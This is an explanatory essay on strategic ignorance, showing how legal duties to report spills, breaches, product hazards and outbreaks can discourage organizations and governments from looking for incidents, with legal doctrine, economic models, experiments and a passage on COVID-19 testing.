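# Strategic ignorance: how duties to report incidents discourage looking for them

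## Why a duty to report can discourage looking

Many laws and treaties require companies, public bodies and governments to report certain harmful events, such as chemical spills, data breaches or disease outbreaks. The duty usually begins when someone learns of the event, so anyone who expects to be worse off for reporting it has a reason not to learn of it. Strategic ignorance means choosing not to find something out because knowing it would have bad consequences or create an obligation.

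Suppose the manager of a chemical plant notices that the gauge on a solvent tank reads lower than it did the night before. The gauge may be faulty, or the tank may be leaking. A soil sample would settle the question by the afternoon. If the soil is clean, the manager has lost the price of a laboratory test. If it is contaminated, the plant may have to report quickly. CERCLA, better known as Superfund, is the US federal law on hazardous releases and their clean-up. It requires the person in charge of a facility to report a hazardous release above a set quantity immediately once he or she "has knowledge" of it, according to *Under CERCLA, who is responsible for reporting releases*, guidance from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The law does not define "immediately", but the legislative history in EPA's *Definition of Immediate for EPCRA and CERCLA Release Notification* puts the ordinary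 limit at 15 minutes after the person in charge has knowledge. Until someone takes the sample, the manager knows only that the gauge reading is odd.

Reporting duties exist to inform people who can act on the news. The 1986 *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, as summarised in the ECOLEX database, requires a state to give its neighbours the information they need to limit the effects of radiation. The US rule *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (eCFR, 2009) requires a hospital that loses patients' data to tell those patients how to protect themselves. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2019) takes reports of dangerous products and can order a firm to warn the public or repair, replace or refund what it sold.

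The same report can harm whoever makes it. It may reveal a violation that carries a penalty. A hospital that loses the records of more than 500 residents of one state must tell prominent media outlets as well as the patients. A firm that reports a product defect may face further investigation by the Commission's staff. Customers may leave, importing countries may ban imports, and injured people may sue. Some laws limit these consequences. The federal rule in J. J. Keller's *Penalties* bars the use of a chemical release report against the person who made it, but only in criminal cases, and with an exception for perjury or false statements.

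Organizations sometimes keep testing even when a finding could harm them. *Fight for food safety*, an article in the meat industry magazine The National Provisioner, describes a legal climate in which finding the bacterium Listeria "feels just as dangerous as missing it", but mainly argues that meat plants sample too much. Part of the pressure comes from genome sequencing, which lets health agencies match bacteria from patients to bacteria from a factory. A plant gains less from not knowing about contamination if it expects others to trace an outbreak back to it.

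### What starts the duty

How much the plant manager gains by skipping the soil sample depends on the trigger, meaning the fact that starts the duty.

Some duties to report begin with the event itself. The nuclear accident convention (United Nations, 1986) obliges a state to notify others "forthwith" in the event of an accident. Under a rule like this, the manager's duty began when the tank leaked, and skipping the sample does not postpone it. Skipping the sample only makes it less likely that anyone will find out. That can still be a considerable advantage, because nobody can report an accident they have not noticed, and the plant is penalized for missing the deadline only if someone later discovers the leak.

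As worded, CERCLA requires a party to report a release only if it has actual knowledge of it. The manager gains most from leaving the soil untested under this standard, because the manager owes no report on an unknown leak, even a large one. The penalties also depend on knowledge. They apply to a person who knows of a release and fails to report it immediately, and to a person who knowingly submits false information.

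Product safety law uses a standard of reasonable belief. A manufacturer, distributor or retailer must report once it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product is dangerous. The Consumer Product Safety Commission tells firms not to wait for certainty, says the first information about a possible hazard may be enough, and lets a firm deny in its own report that the product is defective. If the plant manager worked under this standard, the low reading might be reportable by itself, and the manager would have a reason to take the sample, since a clean result could show that there was nothing to report. Firms normally have no more than 10 days for such checks, according to the text of the rule on LegalFix. But a manager who wanted to avoid reports would now prefer a tank without a gauge, because a gauge could produce a reading that had to be reported.

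Constructive knowledge, which treats a party as knowing what reasonable care would have shown it, is meant to reach that manager too. The Commission will deem a firm to know what it would have learned by exercising "due care to ascertain the truth of complaints", including the results of a prompt investigation that the firm never made. Similarly, under the health data rules, the 60-day limit for telling patients runs from the first day on which the hospital knew of the breach or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". The rules also place the burden of proof on the hospital. Once an improper disclosure of records has come to light, they presume a breach, and the hospital's best defence is a risk assessment showing a low probability that anyone compromised the data.

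Under constructive knowledge, the plant manager's clock would start with or without the soil sample, so the manager would gain no legal advantage by waiting. In practice, someone must still discover the leak and establish what a careful manager would have done about the low gauge reading. If few plants take soil samples after a low reading, skipping one may look reasonable. A duty to investigate weakens that argument because it requires the sample itself.

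### Ignorance, concealment and negligence

Four managers could fail to report the same leak for four different reasons. The first takes a soil sample, reads the positive result and puts it in a drawer. This is concealment, because the manager knows of a reportable event and keeps it from people entitled to know. The second suspects a leak but chooses strategic ignorance, leaving the soil untested because a positive result would have to go to the regulator. The third is careless and never looks at the gauge, or looks and forgets, without thinking about the report. The fourth knows that the gauge sticks every few weeks, that the last ten samples were clean and that sampling closes the loading bay for a day, and reasonably decides that the test isn't worth the disruption. That decision may have been sound even if the tank turns out to be leaking.

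If the reporting duty disappeared overnight, the strategically ignorant manager would take the sample, because a leak wastes solvent and may poison a well. The careless manager would still forget, and the thrifty one would still wait. Motives are often mixed. A manager can think the test is poor value and also dread the result, and economists who model the decision include both concerns in one calculation.

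Someone determined not to report is usually safer staying ignorant than concealing what they know. Investigators can still find a hidden test result, because the laboratory keeps a copy, a technician remembers the conversation, and the accounts department has the invoice. If nobody takes the sample, there is no result to find.

Not looking is also often legal. According to the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's *Commons Ignorance* (2004), polluters and makers of hazardous products in the United States have no legal duty to produce information about their activities unless they fall within particular regulated categories. Wagner finds that the law sometimes excuses them from monitoring or reporting harm even when there are signs that it is likely. The risk of lawsuits also discourages looking. Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance* (1997) argues that a manufacturer that does no safety research can generally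 avoid liability, because injured people and government programs are unlikely to do the research. A manufacturer that does the research may give vital evidence to the lawyers who sue it, and the courts offer no reliable immunity in return for an exemplary testing program. The argument is strongest for slow harms such as cancer, which outsiders find hard to trace to one product. It is weaker for harms that outsiders may notice, such as a solvent leak that neighbours can smell.

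### Willful blindness

Courts sometimes treat a person who avoided learning the truth as though they knew it. This doctrine is called willful blindness, and the US Supreme Court set out its requirements in the patent case *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011).

SEB, a French company, held a US patent on a deep fryer that stayed cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer that Global-Tech owned, bought one of the fryers in Hong Kong, copied everything except its cosmetic features and sold the copies to an American company, Sunbeam. Pentalpha had hired a lawyer to check whether the design infringed any patents, but did not tell the lawyer that it had copied SEB's fryer. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and raised no objection. When SEB sued, Pentalpha said it had not known of the patent until it heard of SEB's earlier suit against Sunbeam, and there was no direct evidence that it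 had known sooner.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the Court, held that the law required knowledge and that willful blindness would satisfy that requirement. To be willfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must deliberately act to avoid learning of it. Alito treated this as a stricter standard than recklessness, which means knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, or negligence, which means not knowing of a risk one should have known of. He wrote that the lower court's test, "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk", was too loose because a known risk may fall well short of a high probability and because indifference requires no active effort to stay ignorant.

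Pentalpha lost even under the stricter test. Its president was an inventor with many US patents, and he knew that goods made for foreign markets usually carry no US patent markings. The Court could see no reason for him to keep the lawyer uninformed except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability". The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the Court had never before let willful blindness substitute for actual knowledge, and that the ruling could extend to all federal crimes that require knowledge. Those would presumably include the crime of failing to report a known chemical release.

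The plant manager could meet this legal test. If the manager felt nearly sure of a leak and called back a technician on the way to take the sample, a jury could find both the belief and the deliberate act. A company that never set up any testing is in a much better position.

A duty to report a release applies to a particular release, but managers can expect leaks without knowing which valves will leak. If a plant has 1,000 valves, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, its managers should expect about ten leaks, and the chance of no leak is below 1 in 20,000. Yet they can honestly believe that any particular valve is probably sound, and without a test they may never suspect one valve more than the rest.

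The requirement of deliberate action is a further obstacle. The Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Macias* (2015) describes a man who carried money for someone else and was convicted of conspiring to distribute cocaine. The appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge's instruction had let the jury convict him merely for not trying to find out where the money came from, even though he had taken no steps to avoid finding out. The Ninth Circuit's *Deliberate Ignorance*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, likewise excludes a defendant who was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

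Courts differ on when ignorance counts as deliberate. A footnote in *Global-Tech* quotes an earlier appeals court decision under which ignorance is deliberate if a person has facts that make a crime particularly likely and "intentionally failed to investigate" them. It is also uncertain whether a standing policy of not looking counts. Wolters Kluwer's *Willful Blindness and Enhanced Damages* recounts two 2019 cases about companies alleged to forbid their staff to read other firms' patents. A Texas federal court let the claim against HTC proceed, reasoning that making and enforcing such a policy could count as deliberate action, but dismissed the claim against Motorola. A company that never thought to test has no policy for a court to examine.

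Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented from the whole approach. "Willful blindness is not knowledge," he wrote, and how much blame it deserves may depend on the reason for it. His example was a defence lawyer who avoids learning whether a client is lying on the stand. This lawyer is not obviously as culpable as one who knowingly arranges perjury.

### Proving why someone did not look

Kennedy also observed that circumstantial facts are usually the only evidence available, because a jury has no direct access to the defendant's mind. State of mind is just as hard to prove outside a courtroom. Tests cost money, raise false alarms and take staff away from other work, so a low rate of testing is weak evidence by itself that an organization is choosing not to know.

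Timing can help show whether the plant stopped testing to save money or to avoid finding something it would have to report. If it took a soil sample after every low reading for years and stopped in the month the reporting duty came into force, the price of sampling does not explain the change. A drop in testing just when a positive result became more likely would also be suspicious. A budget cut in the same month would weaken either inference.

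Comparing the party's conduct with their usual habits can serve the same purpose. Justia's *United States v. Chogsom* (2019) summarises the case of Tantchev, a shipper whose customers had packed stolen cars into containers that he exported. Tantchev said he had not known. The appeals court that had ordered a new trial for Macias upheld the willful blindness instruction this time, because the jury could hold it against Tantchev that he scrutinised the containers less than another part of his business. The Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Tantchev* (2019) describes him as an experienced shipper who had "cut off his normal curiosity".

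Internal documents are the most direct evidence that an organization avoided looking for a problem because it would have to report it. An email advising against a soil sample because the plant would have to report the result is close to proof. But people with this motive have good reason not to write it down, so the absence of such an email is only weak evidence of innocence.

Sometimes a regulator or a university offers to do the testing at no charge. A manager who refuses cannot cite the laboratory fee, but may have reasons other than avoiding a reportable result. Sampling may still close the loading bay for a day or produce a false alarm that takes weeks to sort out.

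A search by someone else is also informative. An inspector may test the soil, or a new owner may carry out a look-back review, a search of old records for incidents missed when they happened. If the newcomer finds many leaks by ordinary methods, it is hard to argue that testing would have been pointless or impossible. The leaks alone don't show what the old manager believed, because a careless manager would have left just as many in the ground. They are better evidence of motive if testing also stopped when the reporting duty began, or if the manager turned down a free sample.

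## What economic models and laboratory experiments predict

### The decision as an inequality

Economists treat a search for incidents as an investment with an uncertain return. A duty to report can make that return negative.

Suppose the firm that owns the plant with the odd gauge reading is considering a full survey of its tanks and pipes. Let p be the probability of a reportable leak. The survey costs c and, for simplicity, always finds a leak if there is one. Finding a leak early saves the firm B in solvent and clean-up costs. Reporting it costs R, which includes fines, lawyers' fees and lost customers. Without a survey, outsiders find an existing leak with probability q. If they do, the firm loses L, which covers fines, lawsuits and the damage from a leak that has had time to spread.

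A firm that does not look expects to lose pqL. A firm that looks pays c for certain and, with probability p, gains B and pays R. With a reporting duty, looking pays only if

p(qL + B − R) > c

Without the duty, R drops out, because the firm can repair the leak and tell nobody.

Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.05, c = $100,000, B = $4 million, q = 0.1, L = $30 million and R = $10 million. Without the duty, the expected value of looking, before subtracting its cost, is 0.05 × ($3 million + $4 million), or $350,000. This is well above the $100,000 cost, so the firm looks. With the duty, the expected value is 0.05 × ($3 million + $4 million − $10 million), or minus $150,000, so the firm does not look.

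The firm would turn down even a free survey, because the value of looking is negative before the survey's price is counted. If another low reading raised p, the chance of a leak, to 0.5, the value of looking would rise to $3.5 million without the duty and fall to minus $1.5 million with it. Firms with the best grounds for suspicion therefore have the most to lose by confirming it, unless suspicion alone is enough to trigger the duty.

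Three changes would each bring the firm to the point where looking just pays for itself.

| | Cost of reporting (R) | Chance that outsiders find the leak (q) | Extra penalty for not having looked | Value of looking, before its cost of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting duty | none | 0.1 | none | $350,000 |
| Reporting duty | $10m | 0.1 | none | −$150,000 |
| Duty, cheaper reporting | $5m | 0.1 | none | $100,000 |
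| Duty, more outside detection | $10m | about 0.27 | none | $100,000 |
| Duty, penalty for not looking | $10m | 0.1 | $50m | $100,000 |

The penalty has to be as large as $50 million because the firm pays it only if outsiders find the leak, which happens one time in ten. The firm would then owe $80 million in total. A firm worth less than that could go bankrupt instead of paying in full, so the threat would work less well on small firms.

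The inequality leaves out the harm to neighbours. If an early warning would spare them $20 million of harm, the survey is worth $1 million to them, ten times what it costs, but the firm still declines it. The inequality also assumes that a firm that finds a leak reports it. A firm that felt safe hiding the result would do the survey and repair the leak quietly. The duty therefore discourages looking mainly among firms that would obey it or fear getting caught if they disobeyed.

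### Product tests and the duty to publish them

Some of the earliest models of this problem concern sellers who can test their products before sale. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) called their conclusion paradoxical: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose."

The model assumes that testing is free. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers know that any seller could have tested, so they take silence as a sign of a bad result. Sellers with good results publish them, which makes the remaining silent sellers look worse, until nearly all sellers prefer to publish. If disclosure is mandatory, a seller with a result has to publish it, so buyers conclude that a silent seller has not tested and do not take silence as a sign of a bad result.

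Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assumed instead that tests cost money. Each firm in their model sells a different product and does not know how much harm the product will cause, but can pay to find out. Buyers know how harmful products are on average but cannot see whether a firm has tested. They will pay what the product is worth to them minus the harm they expect, so a firm with a dangerous product earns less.

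In a simple invented example, a product costs nothing to make, and buyers value it at anything from zero to $10, with every value equally common. The harm to each buyer is either zero or $4, with equal probability. If buyers know that the product is safe, the firm's best price is $5, half of them buy, and the firm earns $2.50 per potential buyer. If they know that it is dangerous, the best price is $3 and the firm earns $0.90. If they know only the average harm of $2, the best price is $4 and the firm earns $1.60.

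Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests must publish whatever it finds. It expects to earn $1.70 per potential buyer, the average of $2.50 and 90 cents. A firm that skips the test earns $1.60, because buyers correctly conclude that it has no result. The test is therefore worth 10 cents per potential buyer.

Under voluntary disclosure, a firm with a good result publishes it and a firm with a bad one stays silent. Buyers cannot distinguish the silent firm from one that never tested, so they are equally wary of both. If half of all firms test, buyers expect about $2.67 of harm from a silent firm, which then earns about $1.34. Testing gives a firm an even chance of earning $2.50 instead, which is worth about 58 cents. Firms whose tests cost between 10 and 58 cents per potential buyer will test only if the law lets them hide a bad result.

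A duty to report lowers the value of testing in two ways. Firms can no longer hide bad results, and those that never test are no longer suspected of hiding them.

Buyers may still be better off with the duty because they see every existing result, whereas voluntary disclosure leads firms to run more tests but lets them publish only the good news. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better for society, and they found no simple condition that determines which. In their 2006 working paper of the same title, they contrast this with Shavell's 1994 model, in which mandatory disclosure was always better. Sellers in that model captured the whole gain from better information, so they already had the right incentive to test.

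The analysis so far has assumed that firms do not pay for the harm their products cause. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Polinsky and Shavell assume that courts set this standard correctly, in which case firms meet it and pay nothing. Buyers therefore bear the harm, so a bad test result reduces sales and the duty to disclose it still discourages testing.

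Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation don't care how dangerous the product is, so the firm loses no sales by publishing a bad result, and a duty to publish doesn't change how much it tests. The firm still has a reason to test, because it needs to know what compensation will cost when it sets its price. If buyers can protect themselves, for example by taking a drug only with meals, the firm may even want to publish bad results.

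Polinsky and Shavell also observe that the problem would disappear if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but the rules they cite are far from perfect. US law required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and did not require them to test how long the brake cables would last.

### Companies that police themselves

A company that monitors its own staff may be gathering evidence against itself. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) examines this problem under the US rule that makes companies liable for crimes their employees commit at work. Monitoring deters some crimes, but it also exposes others that would have stayed hidden, and the company is fined for those. Suppose employees commit ten crimes a year without monitoring and the authorities discover one. Monitoring cuts the number of crimes to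 six, but the authorities now learn of three, so the company pays three fines instead of one. A larger fine would make monitoring even less attractive.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, distinguished prevention from policing. Raising the pay of law-abiding managers may prevent crimes without making the remaining ones easier to detect, so strict liability gives a company good reason to do it. Monitoring, investigating and reporting all raise the chance of punishment, so strict liability can discourage them. They favoured high penalties with a reduction for companies that police themselves. Even a company that did everything asked of it would pay a substantial amount, because otherwise it could expand a harmful business without bearing the cost.

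A company may sincerely promise its staff that it will investigate and report any crime, but once a crime has happened, keeping the promise costs money. Employees can foresee this and may not believe the promise.

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) contains the model closest to the case of the leaking tank. The paper begins with the Coors Brewing Company, which paid for an environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. The state health department then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about without the company's review.

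In one of their examples, the regulator has a 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation if the firm has investigated and 15 per cent if it has not, because investigations leave documents and witnesses behind. Suppose the violation does $1 million of harm. To make an informed firm take that harm fully into account, the regulator must set the fine at about $3.3 million, so that the expected fine is $1 million. A firm that has not investigated is half as likely to be fined, so its expected fine is only $500,000. This gives it too little reason to search for problems it could fix cheaply. It may also find problems that cost too much to fix, in which case investigating only doubles its expected fine.

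A duty to report would widen the gap. If informed firms obeyed it, the regulator would learn of every violation they found, and a $1 million fine would be enough for them. A firm that had not looked would then expect to pay only $150,000.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic remedy is to fine firms more if they did not investigate. At the detection rates above, the fine would be about $6.7 million for a firm that had not looked and $3.3 million for one that had, so both would expect to pay $1 million. Regulators rarely know how hard a firm looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose using indirect signs.

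One sign of whether a firm investigated is how the regulator found the violation. Suppose that a revealing document exposes 70 per cent of the investigating firms the regulator catches, but only 20 per cent of the other firms it catches. The regulator can then set the fine at one and one-third times the harm when it finds such a document and eight times the harm when it does not. (The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but that figure does not fit its calculation.) Another proposal, "inverse negligence", adds a fine for any violation that the firm would have fixed had it known. Criminal law usually treats people more harshly if they knew of a harm, whereas this rule would punish firms for not knowing. To apply it, a regulator would need a good estimate of repair costs.

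Strict liability removes the problem in Polinsky and Shavell's model but not in Pfaff and Sanchirico's, because the two models rest on different assumptions about detection. Polinsky and Shavell assume that every injured buyer receives compensation, so a firm cannot avoid paying by staying ignorant. Pfaff and Sanchirico assume that the regulator misses many violations, and misses more of them when the firm has not investigated. Their assumption is more realistic for slow cancers that nobody can trace to one product, or for a leak under a loading bay.

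### Where the models fit incident reporting badly

The two models of product testing concern shoppers rather than regulators, so a firm can advertise a good test result and sell more. A hospital would win few patients by announcing that it had searched its computer logs and found no intruder. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a test always has some value to the firm, even under mandatory disclosure, because the result may be good news and the firm can adjust its price. Firms therefore go on testing if their tests are cheap enough. Incident reporting often lacks these rewards, which is why the survey in the worked example could have negative value.

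Unlike shoppers, who can only refuse to buy, a regulator can demand records, order a repair or send an inspector. It can also schedule more inspections at plants that never report anything, which raises q for the firms that may be avoiding a search. But a firm that looked and found nothing would get the same extra inspections unless it could prove that it had looked.

The environmental model includes a regulator but treats the firm as a single decision-maker. A plant manager may not weigh the same consequences as the owners. If outsiders would probably take ten years to find the leak and the manager plans to leave in two, someone else will bear most of L, while the trouble of reporting would start this week. In a government, early discovery may benefit the public but impose costs on an export industry with good access to ministers. The inequality still describes such a choice, but B, R and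 L are then political gains and losses that are hard to put in dollars.

### Experiments on willful ignorance

All these models assume that people will give up useful information when it has awkward consequences. Experimenters have tested that assumption directly. They usually call the behavior "willful ignorance", which in their work means the same as strategic ignorance and is unrelated to the legal doctrine of willful blindness.

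In the standard experiment, from Dana, Weber and Kuang's *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), one participant chose between two options that also determined another person's payment. Option A paid the chooser $6 and the other person $1. Option B paid each of them $5. When choosers could see all the payments, 74 per cent picked B, giving up $1 so that the other person would get $4 more.

In a second version, choosers saw only their own payments. A coin toss had decided whether the other person's payments were the same as before or swapped, which made A better for both people. Choosers could click a button to find out, at no charge. Grossman and Hua (2025) report in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* that 44 per cent did not click. When the two people's interests conflicted, 37 per cent picked B, half the earlier rate, and everyone who had not clicked took the $6.

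Some participants may have stayed ignorant only because clicking the button took effort. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two folders, one showing the other person's payments and one hiding them. Choosers had to open one or the other, so staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. The experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Still, 53 per cent opened the folder that hid the payments. Where interests conflicted, 22 per cent picked B, compared with 78 per cent when choosers could not avoid the information. These percentages are rough because the experiment had only 54 students, half of them choosers.

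The basic finding has held up in much larger samples. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combined 56 treatment effects from experiments of this type, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Forty per cent of participants avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

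The rate of avoidance ranged from 16 to 73 per cent in the 14 studies for which Grossman and Hua had figures. People avoid information less when it is cheaper to get and more when they are short of time. Some studies, including some with Norwegian participants, found no effect. In one experiment, the rate fell sharply when participants had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing, and fell further when the information appeared unless they declined it. If the same holds in a workplace, a monitor that runs until someone switches it off should lead to less avoidance than a test that someone must order.

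Why people avoid the information is less certain. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (2023), Exley and Kessler report a version of the experiment in which both payments went to other people. Choosers had nothing to gain from either option, so they could not use ignorance to excuse selfishness, but many still did not look. Across six studies with 6,421 participants, the wish to protect one's image explained less than half as much avoidance as the usual comparison had suggested. Laziness, inattention and confusion may explain some of the rest, so some of these participants may have been more like the careless plant manager than the strategically ignorant one.

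### An experiment with fines

None of those participants risked a fine. Murphy and Stranlund (2005), in *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*, created conditions closer to those a regulated firm faces. Each of 180 students chose how likely an "accident" would be, and riskier choices earned more money. Students then faced a 60 per cent chance of an audit, and those who were audited after an accident paid $2.50, so the expected fine for an accident was $1.50.

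In some rounds, students could disclose an accident and pay a smaller, certain fine. Sometimes they found out for free whether an accident had happened, and sometimes finding out cost 20 cents. They decided in advance whether they would disclose. The table gives the number who committed to disclosing and the number of accidents expected from the risks that all 180 students chose. When students had no option to disclose, the expected number of accidents was 92.

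| Fine for a disclosed accident | Disclosers, finding out is free | Accidents | Disclosers, finding out costs 20 cents | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.35 | 38 | 83 | not tried | not tried |
| $1.50 | 79 | 91 | 66 | 86 |
| $0.97 | 117 | 112 | 94 | 99 |
| $0.60 | not tried | not tried | 134 | 119 |

When finding out was free, a fine of $1.50 led 79 students to disclose, with no significant change in accidents. Charging 20 cents to find out reduced that number to 66, and at another fine it reduced the number from 117 to 94. Lower fines led many more students to disclose, but those students also took less care, and accidents rose. When students had to pay to find out, they needed a larger discount on the fine to make looking worthwhile, and the discount that Murphy and Stranlund calculated for this purpose led to more accidents than having no disclosure option.

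The same trade-off applies to the leaking tank. Cutting the cost of reporting from $10 million to $5 million gets the firm to look, but it also makes a leak cheaper, so the firm may spend less on maintaining its valves. A penalty for not having looked avoids this side effect. Murphy and Stranlund expect the trade-off to arise under mandatory reporting as well, although reporting was voluntary for the students in their experiment.

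### From students to firms and states

The percentages from these games are poor estimates of how often a chemical company or a health ministry avoids looking. Exley and Kessler got similar results when they raised the payments tenfold, but that meant $6 instead of 60 cents. A firm that would lose $10 million by reporting an incident has a much stronger temptation to stay ignorant, but it also has lawyers who can warn it about willful blindness, and perhaps safety staff who would be embarrassed to have missed a leak. Experiments that pay students small amounts cannot show which of these influences is stronger.

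The students also knew the odds and decided alone within minutes. In a large organization, one person may suspect a leak, another may control the testing budget and a third may have to sign the report. Each can leave the matter to the others, so the soil may go untested without anyone deciding against it. Governments also have reasons to look or not to look that are missing from a game between two anonymous students, such as elections, trade bans and what they expect other governments to do. For example, a state that expects its neighbours to hide their outbreaks may see little point in finding its own first.

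## COVID-19 testing and case counts

The International Health Regulations are the main international law on disease outbreaks that may cross borders. They bind 196 countries, including all 194 members of the World Health Organization (WHO), according to WHO's overview, *International Health Regulations*. They require governments to look for outbreaks as well as report them, but a government can still gain by looking less. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a few leaders cut back testing or counting, or said they would like to.

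### How the Regulations work

Article 5 of the International Health Regulations, as set out in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), gives each state five years, with possible extensions of up to four more, to build the capacity to detect, assess and report outbreaks. Under Annex 1, local health services throughout the country must be able to notice illness or death above the level expected for the time and place, and national officials must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours.

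Officials use a flow chart to decide whether the state must report an event to WHO. The state must report even one unusual case of certain diseases, such as smallpox and SARS. For most other diseases, officials answer four questions: whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it may spread abroad, and whether it may lead to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO. A likely trade ban therefore counts toward the duty to report, although it is also a government's best reason to keep quiet.

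A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event, not of the first illness. Annex 1 requires only that states be able to assess an event within 48 hours, so a government that never makes the assessment has not clearly missed a deadline for reporting the event.

Suppose ten nurses at a district hospital develop pneumonia in the same week. A health ministry that fears a travel ban might decline to send their samples to a laboratory. It would still have a duty to report, because the guidance on the flow chart lists illness among health staff as a sign of serious impact and an unknown cause as a sign of an unusual event. The ministry would therefore have to answer yes to two questions even without a laboratory result. It could more effectively escape the duty by avoiding the assessment altogether, perhaps by leaving the district without anyone whose job is to report clusters of pneumonia.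 This would breach the duty to maintain surveillance, but officials in Geneva would find a vacant post harder to notice than a missing report.

A state that has notified WHO must continue to report information, including the number of cases and deaths, but only information "available to it". This limit mattered in 2020, when every government knew about the virus but it was unclear how many infections each would find. A government that tested fewer people had fewer cases to report. Annex 1 sets no minimum number of tests, whereas polio programmes have numerical targets for how thoroughly to search.

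Articles 9 and 10 let WHO use reports from sources other than the state concerned, such as doctors, journalists or other governments, but WHO must ask that state to verify them. The state has 24 hours to reply and supply whatever information it has. Other governments must, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours about infected people arriving from abroad. WHO can offer to help assess an outbreak on site, but the state may refuse.

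A state that reports an event to WHO gets some protection, because WHO generally may not share the report with other governments until the event meets certain conditions, such as confirmed international spread. This restriction does not cover what WHO learns from the press. But the International Health Regulations contain no fines, and a state that accuses another of breaking them must first try negotiation.

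### What changed in 2024

WHO's member states amended the Regulations at the World Health Assembly in June 2024, after COVID-19 had exposed their weaknesses. Officials must now put clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause through the flow chart, which makes the ten nurses harder to overlook. A state with too little information to complete the chart "should" now consult WHO, rather than "may". The same change in wording means that WHO "should" tell other states about a serious risk if the affected state refuses its help.

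The amendments also created a financing mechanism, which could make surveillance cheaper for poor countries, and a committee to oversee implementation. The committee must be "non-punitive". The 24-hour reporting deadline still starts when a country assesses an event, so the main advantage of not assessing remains.

The new text took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025, and WHO lists it as applying to 182 of the 196 states. A rejected amendment does not take effect for the state that rejected it, but states can withdraw a rejection at any time, so the number may rise. Four countries that had rejected an earlier set of amendments had an extra year. The Brussels Times' *USA rejects WHO amendments to combat pandemics* reports that the United States rejected the changes as a violation of its sovereignty, after President Donald Trump had already decided to leave WHO.

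### How outsiders can detect too little testing

A low case count can mean that few people are infected or that few people have had a test. Test positivity, the share of tests that come back positive, helps tell the two apart.

In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 1,000 are infected. With only 500 tests, doctors would use them on the sickest patients and might find 150 infections, a positivity of 30 per cent. With 10,000 tests, they would also reach people with mild symptoms and people who had met a patient, and might find 400 infections, a positivity of 4 per cent. Testing less would give the town fewer reported cases but a much higher positivity, so it could not easily make both figures look good. In May 2020 WHO suggested that a positivity below 5 per cent for two weeks, with thorough surveillance, was one sign that an epidemic was under control.

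A high positivity rate does not show why testing is scarce. A rate of 30 per cent can occur because a government lacks testing chemicals or because it wants to avoid bad news. The rate also depends on who gets tested, and officials can lower it by repeatedly testing people at little risk. Nobody can calculate it for a country that publishes no test results.

Excess deaths are a check that does not depend on testing. Statisticians estimate how many people would have died in a normal year and subtract that from the number who died. For 2020 and 2021, WHO estimated 14.8 million excess deaths worldwide, with a range of 13.2 to 16.6 million, while governments had reported 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths. The estimate includes people who died because hospitals were full, and lockdowns lowered it by preventing some deaths from other causes. It also relies on death registers. Many countries had no usable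 monthly figures, so WHO's statisticians predicted their deaths from conditions there and from what had happened elsewhere.

Antibody surveys test blood samples for signs of past infection, including in people who never felt ill. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tested leftover blood from ten places in the United States, taken between late March and early May 2020, and estimated that infections were 6 to 24 times as numerous as reported cases. A review of African surveys found a typical ratio of 97 infections to each reported case by late 2021, with countries ranging from 10 to 958. Governments that were trying to count cases commonly missed this many, so a large gap alone is poor evidence that a government preferred not to know.

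Other countries can also test travellers on arrival. This requires no cooperation from the government of the country they left, but travellers tend to be richer and more urban than other people, and many had to test negative before boarding. A few positive results can show that a virus is circulating in that country, but not how widely.

### The United States

The American record provides unusually good evidence of motive, because the president described his motive in public, but much weaker evidence that he acted on it.

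On 6 March 2020, Trump visited the CDC in Atlanta while the cruise ship Grand Princess waited off California with infected people aboard. The United States had about 240 known cases and 11 deaths. According to a White House transcript (2020), Trump said he would rather keep the passengers on the ship because "I like the numbers being where they are". He said he did not want the total to double because of one ship. He added that his experts wanted to bring the passengers ashore and that he had left the decision to them. When a reporter asked whether he was putting attractive numbers ahead of treatment, he said no.

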